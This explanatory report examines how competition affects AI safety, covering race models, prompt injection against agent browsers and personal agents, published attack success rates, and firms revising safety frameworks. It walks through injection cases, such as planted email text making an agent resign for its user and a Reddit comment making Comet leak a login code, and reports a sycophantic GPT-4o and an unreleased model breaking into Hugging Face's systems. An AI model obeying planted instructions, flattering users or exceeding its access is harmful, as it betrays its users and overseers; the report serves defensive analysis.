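Competition can also encourage developers to prioritize safety. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about catastrophic risk, accepts that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can change how competition affects safety.

Rivals have a reason to compete on safety if buyers can observe it. In the used-car example, buyers who could recognise a good car would pay $3,000 for it, and owners would sell. Independent testing might do the same for software, but it matters who pays for the tests. The American government once evaluated the security of products it meant to use itself. Under a later European scheme, the seller paid and could look for the most lenient evaluator. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, kept this arrangement, and Anderson did not find it satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed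 cases he had worked on.

Competition can also increase spending on safety when the company bears the loss from accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier of an AI model and several businesses that build on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the loss through fines or a damaged reputation. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But more rivals can reduce what each agency spends, because each earns less. The supplier may also spend too little, since it bears none of the accident costs and its fees capture only part of the benefit of safety. Browser makers were more like the supplier than the agencies. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors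 but not catastrophes.

Rules that bind every rival can remove the penalty for being careful. In the two-team race with a 50% chance of disaster, each team has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took every precaution, each team's expected payoff would rise to 0.5. But a team that did so alone would win only one race in eight, reducing its expected payoff to 0.125. Both teams therefore gain from a rule that neither would follow alone. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard also raises spending on safety if regulators enforce it perfectly, though a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. The publication deadlines that seem to have sped up browser patches had a similar advantage because they applied to all the companies.

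### What to look for in AI

Anderson's argument implies that it matters who pays after an accident. If an AI agent sends a customer's files to a stranger, the developer might compensate the customer, or the customer might have to bear the loss. It also matters who chooses and pays the people who test AI systems for danger.

Applying the model of Armstrong and colleagues mainly requires knowing how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions and how close its rivals are. Public rankings of AI models make it easy to see how close rivals are, which is not necessarily good for safety. Enmity is harder to measure, and it need not involve dislike. A developer that hurries because it thinks a less responsible company would otherwise win has high enmity in the model's sense, even if its intentions are good.

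Given the Toulouse model, it matters whether early customers stay, whether the leading systems share the same weaknesses, and whether a company can withdraw a product that proves dangerous. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. This complicates the proposal to support downloadable models, which might weaken the first mover's advantage but also make mistakes permanent.

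The experiment suggests checking the order of events. If a developer relaxes a precaution soon after a rival does, it may be copying the rival, or both may be responding to the same customers or new technology. Internal documents that give the reason for the change would be much better evidence than the dates alone.

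## Do AI companies release agent features before they can secure them?

AI companies do release agent features before they can secure them, and some say so openly. In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that could click and type for its user. The main new threat to such agents is prompt injection, which is text planted in material an AI system reads that the system then follows as if its user had written it. Two months after releasing Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Perplexity, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have all released agents open to the same attack.

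AI developers had known about prompt injection since 2022 when they released agents, whereas Netscape did not know about most of JavaScript's security holes when it shipped the language. But most of these developers included defences at launch, unlike Microsoft, which copied JavaScript without the same-origin policy. The agents differ a good deal in how much protection they had at launch and how much access their developers gave them.

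### How prompt injection works

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's own tests:

1. An attacker sends the user an email. It contains instructions, meant for an AI agent, to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.
2. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply.
3. The agent goes through the inbox as part of this job and reads the attacker's email.
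4. The agent takes the instructions for the user's own. It resigns on the user's behalf and never writes the out-of-office reply.

The same-origin policy cannot prevent this, because it restricts only the scripts in web pages. The agent acts as the user, so it can see every page and is already logged in to the user's bank and email accounts. If it reads instructions on one site and carries them out on another, the second site receives an ordinary request from the user's browser, with the user's cookies. Prompt injection does not require a bug in the browser, unlike the method Bell Labs researchers used to spy on people's browsing in 1997.

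Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website's database carries it out. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this fails for language models. The user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model as a single stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can label the outside text and train the model to ignore any instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them.

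In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that companies building AI into most of their software could face a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites used databases and few of those sites had defences. Better defaults came after a decade of data leaks, but David C thinks there may be no complete fix for the weaknesses in AI software.

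### Comet and Atlas

Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser in July 2025. That month, researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, its agent followed the instructions without any further click from the user. It fetched a login code from the user's email and posted it where the attacker could read it. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet had passed the page to its model without separating it from the user's request.

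Perplexity made a first fix within two days of the report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A later fix seemed to work on 13 August. Brave published the details a week later, then tested again and found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack.

Brave was building an agent for its own browser, so it stood to gain from this story. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw, and Brave later found others elsewhere. By October, Brave was calling prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers", in a post that Willison quotes in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*.

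OpenAI took more precautions with Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or reach other programs on the computer. It paused on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, until the user was watching, and users could run it without their logins. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations.

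OpenAI also warned Atlas users that attackers might break through the safeguards and act on sites where the users were logged in, as Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reports. Within two days, people were posting successful prompt injections online, according to Fortune (2025).

In December OpenAI described another defence, an AI attacker that it had trained to look for injections. The attacker tries an idea on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning to see what went wrong, and tries again. It found methods that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported, including some that led the agent through dozens of steps. OpenAI retrained the agent to resist them and gave the new model to every Atlas user, but published no success rates from before or after the retraining.

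In June 2026 the company added a stricter "Lockdown Mode" for the small set of users who might need it, as Bonifacic (2026) describes them in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*. Atlas lasted less than a year. OpenAI scheduled it to close on 9 August 2026 and moved its browsing agent into the ChatGPT desktop app, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*. The move did not remove the agent's weakness.

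### Agents inside Chrome

Anthropic began more cautiously, with an extension that let Claude work inside Google's Chrome. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers and said the company had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release. Users chose which sites Claude could visit. Claude asked before it bought or published anything, and it could not open financial sites.

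Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan that November, with better detectors for planted instructions. It extended the beta to all paid plans in December and released the extension generally in 2026. By then, a separate program checked each action against the user's request before Claude carried it out, and users no longer had to approve every action.

Removing those approvals may not take away much protection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Still, relying on a bored person to notice a rare bad request is a weak defence.

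Google described its defences for Chrome's own agent while the agent was still in preview. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, sets out what amounts to a same-origin policy for agents. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe:

1. A part of the system that never sees the web pages decides which sites the job needs.
2. It lets the agent read the recipe site, and lets it read, click and type on the grocer's site. The user's bank is on neither list.
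3. The recipe page contains planted instructions to open the bank's site. The agent tries to follow them.
4. The browser asks for a check on whether the bank has anything to do with groceries, and the agent does not get in.

A second model also reviews each action. It receives a description of the action but not the page, so planted text cannot reach it directly. Both checks rely on AI judgement about what is relevant, so they are less certain than the old policy's comparison of two addresses. Google started with a simpler version that tracked the sites where the agent could act, without the separate list of sites it could read. Parker gives no success rates for attacks.

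### Connecting models to other tools

Agents also read material from other programs. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools such as calendars and databases. The first version left out authentication, the step in which a server checks who is connecting, so developers had to add their own. A revision in March 2025 defined a standard method but did not require it.

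This is a fairly clear case of a feature released before it was secured. The gap mattered less for tools running on the user's own computer, as they did when Anthropic's desktop app first used the protocol. But a server on the internet without such a check would accept requests from anyone who found it.

Authentication does not stop prompt injection, however. In Anthropic's example, a genuine, trusted connection to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can still deliver a file in which a stranger has planted instructions. ActiveX signatures had the same limitation. A tool on somebody else's server can also change after the user has approved it. Anthropic advises people to try unfamiliar tools on fake data first.

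### Muse and Dots

The personal agents of autumn 2026 have more access than the browser agents of 2025, and they keep working when the user is away. Meta launched one, Muse, on 8 September. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a Meta vice-president writes that staff had used it since early 2026 and that handing over their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned".

Meta designed Muse assuming that attackers would sometimes mislead it. Each user's agent runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, inside a sealed-off area that does not contain the user's real passwords. A separate program called the Sentinel controls the agent's dealings with the outside world, and the agent cannot override it. Other models scan what Muse reads for planted instructions. Before the launch, Meta paid invited researchers to report flaws. It then opened the programme to everyone, offering up to $130,000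 for a prompt injection that affects one user and up to $300,000 for the most serious reports.

Researchers still found serious flaws within weeks:

- On 21 September Patrick Wardle, a former NSA employee, showed that malicious software already on a Mac could take control of the owner's Muse through an undocumented setting. Wardle used it to find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta removed the setting within a day, according to Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*.
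- An outside researcher reported a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's cloud computer. Meta strengthened its safety warning, as Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story, reports.
- In November researchers described a chain of flaws that let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats (Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*).

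Wardle found an ordinary programming mistake, unrelated to prompt injection. It was much like Netscape's guessable keys and just as easy to fix. Agents have bugs like this as well as the new weakness to prompt injection, and such bugs do more damage in a program that can open its owner's email.

OpenAI's dots are also agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 2026) lists a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts.

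On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers and let the dots log in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. If the password is stored in the password manager 1Password, the model never sees it, but an agent that follows hidden instructions could still misuse the account while it is signed in. OpenAI says its protections against such instructions reduce the risk without removing it, so it extended the agent's access while the weakness remained.

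### How often do attacks succeed?

Anthropic has published more figures than the other companies. In August 2025 it tested the pilot version of Claude against 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. In November, when its newest model was Opus 4.5 (Opus 5 and Fable 5 came later), it used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each task. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from 2026, reports a harder test with attacks from professional testers.

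| Test | Model | Attacks that worked without the added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026 | Fable 5 | not given | 0.3% |

The models and safeguards improved. With the best protection available, the share of attacks that succeeded on the 2026 test fell from about one in six to almost none. Anthropic retired its original test because every attack in it failed against its newest models, even without extra safeguards.

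In November 2025, Opus 4.5's safeguards seemed to stop most of the attacks that got past the model. They made almost no difference against the stronger attacks of 2026, and the attack success rate was about twelve times as high. Anthropic changed its grading method and some settings between the tests, which may explain part of the gap. But the most likely reason is that the detectors had learned to recognise the attacks known in 2025. The safeguards that have a 0% attack success rate today could do as badly against new attacks.

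The November test also covered the safeguards from the start of the pilot, which reduced attackers' success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. So the first 1,000 users had much less protection from a persistent attacker than later users did.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan, an outside security company, found that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Competing models from Google and OpenAI did worse, with rates as high as 92%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after 100 attempts would be about 99% (1 − 0.953^100). The observed 63% suggests that Opus 4.5 reliably resisted some attacks, however often the attacker tried.

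For Opus 4.7, a later model, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of about 0.1% for one attempt on a Gray Swan test and 5% to 6% after 100 attempts. That is a large improvement, but even 0.1% matters when an attack is easy to repeat. If a million agents read the same planted comment and 0.1% of them obeyed it, the attacker would reach 1,000 people.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which arrive in outside material, and 99.99% of direct ones (Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The companies use different attacks and count success differently, so their results can't be used to compare how safe their agents are.

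### Has anyone solved it?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attack worked on Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but it falls short of a solution. Zero successes in a random sample of 129 real scenarios would still be consistent with a weakness in up to about 2% of all scenarios, and this sample was not random, since real attackers look for whatever the testers missed. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

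The statements that prompt injection may be permanent date from December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But David C's argument was about how language models work, which has not changed. Anthropic says on its help page for the Chrome extension that the chances of an attack "are still non-zero", although it reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests.

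A more practical standard than complete security is whether an agent is protected well enough for what it can do. If no complete fix is coming, requiring complete security would mean never releasing an agent. A one-in-a-thousand failure rate may be fine for an agent that compares flight prices but much too high for one that can empty a bank account.

### What companies can repair, and how fast

AI companies can deliver fixes much faster than browser makers could in the 1990s. Netscape's users had to download each corrected version themselves, and many of Explorer's users were still running old versions in 2008. OpenAI runs its models on its own computers, so it could replace the model behind Atlas for all users at once. Google can send fixes through Chrome's automatic updates.

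But fixes for AI models are less dependable than fixes for browsers were. When Netscape corrected the way it chose random numbers, the old attack stopped working, and anybody could check the new code to see why. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions comes from training and is spread across billions of numbers, so developers can't remove it by correcting a line of code. Instead, they show the model many examples of attacks and reward it for ignoring them. This makes similar attacks less likely to work but doesn't rule any out. Blocking suspicious phrases is no better, because an attacker can reword the instructions in endless ways. Websites that tried to filter scripts out of comments had much the same trouble.

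Companies can protect agents more firmly by building limits into the ordinary software around the model. If an agent never holds a password, planted text cannot make it reveal one. David C passes on a simple rule that an agent reading a stranger's message should have no more power than its owner would give that stranger. The rule is sound, but it makes agents less useful. An assistant that loses access to the calendar whenever it opens an outside email cannot arrange a meeting with a new client, which is the sort of job people want it to do. Agent developers are therefore tempted to leave out such limits, for the same reason Microsoft left ActiveX controls unconfined.

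The industry has learned from browser history to assume that some attacks will succeed. The engineers behind the better agent designs of 2025 and 2026 made that assumption from the start, so their designs resemble Chrome's sandbox more than the browsers of the 1990s.

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. They can release a safer version but cannot update or recall the copies people already have. Anyone running an old copy has to notice the problem and replace it, much as Explorer's users did in 2008. They can also put limits around the model, if they know they need to.

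### The case for releasing early to a few people

Anthropic defended its pilot by arguing that a laboratory cannot reproduce how people really browse. Testers do not know what users will ask for, which sites they will visit or what attackers will invent. A company can learn these things by giving the agent to a small group who know the risks and keep it away from sensitive accounts, then fixing what goes wrong before letting more people use it. Google similarly expected to adjust its lists of permitted sites once it saw how they affected real tasks.

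Anthropic did roughly what it had promised, widening access in stages and publishing lower attack rates as it went. In April 2026 it also withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it judged that the model could do too much damage.

The programmer Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name, called the pilot's 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such a tool could be a good idea without fully reliable protection. It is also hard to tell how much the pilot taught Anthropic, because the company trains Claude to resist attacks drawn from automated attackers, hired testers and the monitoring of real use, and does not say how much each contributed. OpenAI's automated attacker found new attack methods without putting any customer at risk.

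However, outsiders found the flaws in Comet and several of those in Muse, and they needed access to the products to find them. Meta's private programme for invited researchers shows that a company can arrange some outside testing before a launch.

The argument for learning from a limited release applies only while the release stays limited. Muse had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, and Wardle revealed the flaw in its Mac app on the 13th day. Even a small pilot puts people who never joined it at risk, because an agent that can read someone's inbox can also leak the messages other people sent them.

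## Do AI companies cut safety work because of their rivals?

AI companies have weakened safety promises because of their rivals, and Anthropic has said so in writing. It is harder to find a company that skipped a test or removed a working safeguard and named a competitor as the reason. Without a stated reason or an internal document, a company could also have released a product early because customers wanted it or because managers believed the risk was small.

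Many specialists expect rivalry to do harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Over three rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. "Competitive dynamics", a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to gain an advantage, tied for the highest average severity. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took new precautions, and a chance of no more than 10% if companies and governments took practical ones. These opinions about the future don't show what companies have done so far.

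### Testing time at OpenAI

By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers to examine a new model from months to days, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One current tester said that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that the tests had become less thorough.

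Eight sources make it likely that testing did get shorter, but the motive is less certain. City AM writes that OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) adds that a former OpenAI researcher had recently warned of an arms race. OpenAI gave a different reason for testing faster in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper's report. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence". It said experts would still examine models in depth.

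Both accounts could be true. A small update needs less testing than an entirely new model, so the comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the cut. But OpenAI decides how often to release models, and its rivals' releases probably influence that decision. OpenAI has since described giving outside testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards so they could see what the models can do, but this access helps only if the testers have time to use it.

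### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own set of rules for dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to such harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision about competitors. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to do four things first:

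- confirm that the risk really had changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

There is a reasonable argument for the clause: if anyone can already buy a dangerous tool from a rival, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to sell a similar one. But a second supplier can still make the tool cheaper and easier to get. OpenAI's leaders would also decide for themselves whether the extra risk was meaningful. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

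The clause is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to lower its requirements because of a rival, but not that it has done so. Because of the second condition, outsiders should be able to tell if it does.

A company can also fall short of its rules without invoking an exception. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented one of the protections that a High rating requires. The protection is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers while they use it heavily inside the company. If the experts were right, OpenAI had broken its own rule, but they gave no evidence that a rival was the reason.

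### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had not persuaded other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards planned for more capable models were very hard for a company to achieve alone. For example, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

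Rivals mainly affect the third reason. A company with no competitors could wait until the protection became possible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

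Anthropic gave up a promise about the future because of what it expected its rivals to do, and this is the best-documented case of rivalry weakening a safety commitment. But Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it kept the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point to a footnote that already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They think Anthropic has changed its starting point more than its principle. It used to begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors lacked them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if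 competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The new commitments apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do the work of a large team of top researchers in a field where fast progress could threaten international security. Suppose that Anthropic is about to build one:

1. No competitor is close. Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
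2. Competitors are close, and all of them can make such an argument. Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.
3. Competitors are close, and one of them is careless. Neither commitment applies.

The third case is the close contest that is especially dangerous in the race models. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but it no longer promises to pause.

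Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought keeping the promise in the policy was dangerous, because a company that must stop when it crosses a threshold has a reason to deny crossing it. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains every few months how dangerous it thinks its models are. But many outside observers believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

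Anthropic has loosened other parts of the policy for reasons that have nothing to do with competitors. Its list of changes includes these:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at the safety level it was about to apply | The dangers at that level did not depend much on such theft |
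| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause | Rivals might go ahead without strong safeguards |
| July 2026 | Let it limit the complete Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

Anthropic made the change in May 2025, the same month it began applying the stricter safeguards. A sceptic could suspect that the company weakened the requirement to meet it sooner, but Anthropic's argument about insiders is plausible, and nothing in the policy shows whether the suspicion is right.

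### Missing and redacted reports

Companies usually publish a safety report with a major model, describing what they tested and what they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without one. Google said its release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Neither company mentioned a rival. Google may have released its model in a hurry, since it did eventually publish a report, but this is unconfirmed.

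In one clearer case, rivalry limited what a company disclosed. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it unusually good access, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

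In this case, Anthropic named its competitors as the reason for withholding evidence about safety, which leaves outsiders with less to check. The motive is hard to classify, because the same secrecy both protects Anthropic's lead and keeps dangerous knowledge from spreading.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

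OpenAI trains a model partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this version, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so the new measure probably rewarded agreeable answers and weakened the influence of the main measure, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of them measured flattery. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this "the wrong call".

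OpenAI set aside a vague safety warning because, it said, users were happy. It did not mention a competitor or a deadline. Competition may explain why user approval carried so much weight, but a monopolist that wanted people to spend more time with its product could have made the same decision. The episode supports the claim that developers favour what users can see, but it does not show that competition is the reason.

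The company later changed its rules, promising to treat problems such as flattery and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.

### Holding models back

Competition does not always lead AI companies to put a valuable model on the market. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. *How good is Mythos?* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack, which it did in at least one of ten attempts.

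In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its safeguards sent some of customers' requests to a weaker model. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have had good reason to leave such safeguards out.

These decisions almost certainly reduced Anthropic's sales, but they may not have set it back much in the race to build better models, because a developer can keep using a model internally after deciding not to sell it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, can only guess that Anthropic withheld it because it might have been specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

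Some restricted releases in 2026 were not voluntary. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to, and that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI has delayed some of its own development for safety reasons, despite competition from its rivals. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI then stopped two weeks of training to prepare models for release and put its largest planned run of that type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the research on Astra also had to wait for stricter security.

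This is fairly strong evidence that a company will slow down while its rivals keep going, at least briefly and after a public embarrassment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after announcing the measures. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, because its models were reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. So both OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their rules as those rules began to constrain them, although OpenAI said it was strengthening its practices.

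### Asking for a slowdown

By September 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic were saying publicly that the race was moving too fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved enough of the safety problem to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes executives who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own.

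Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek an international agreement. Anthropic committed immediately to admitting the outside evaluators, but the limits on speed depended on others. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated approach would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

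These calls are at least as consistent with the companies yielding to competitive pressure as with their resisting it, though people sometimes cite them as proof of resistance. As the two-team race model suggests, a company under pressure would ask for a common rule and keep competing until it got one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* supports this reading. It reports how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It adds that "we would expect these numbers to shift" if companies coordinated. This implies that Anthropic would run its research differently if its rivals slowed down too.

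There are also less flattering explanations for a company's support for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A general slowdown would suit whichever company was ahead. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. Yet OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's plan even though they were behind. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

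In November the companies began discussing numbers. Pachocki suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

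Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a developer could respect the limit and still produce a much more capable model.

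Rivalry normally encourages secrecy, so these disclosures have some significance. Progress shows no sign yet of slowing. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that a standard measure of OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Most of that acceleration came before the calls for restraint, so the figures can't show whether the calls will have any effect.

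### Comparing the companies with each other and with Netscape

The latest independent comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Seven experts on AI and governance graded nine companies in six areas, including transparency, safety frameworks and governance. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first and led in five of the six areas, though the panel criticised its military work. The industry as a whole did badly on preparing for catastrophic threats, according to *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026).

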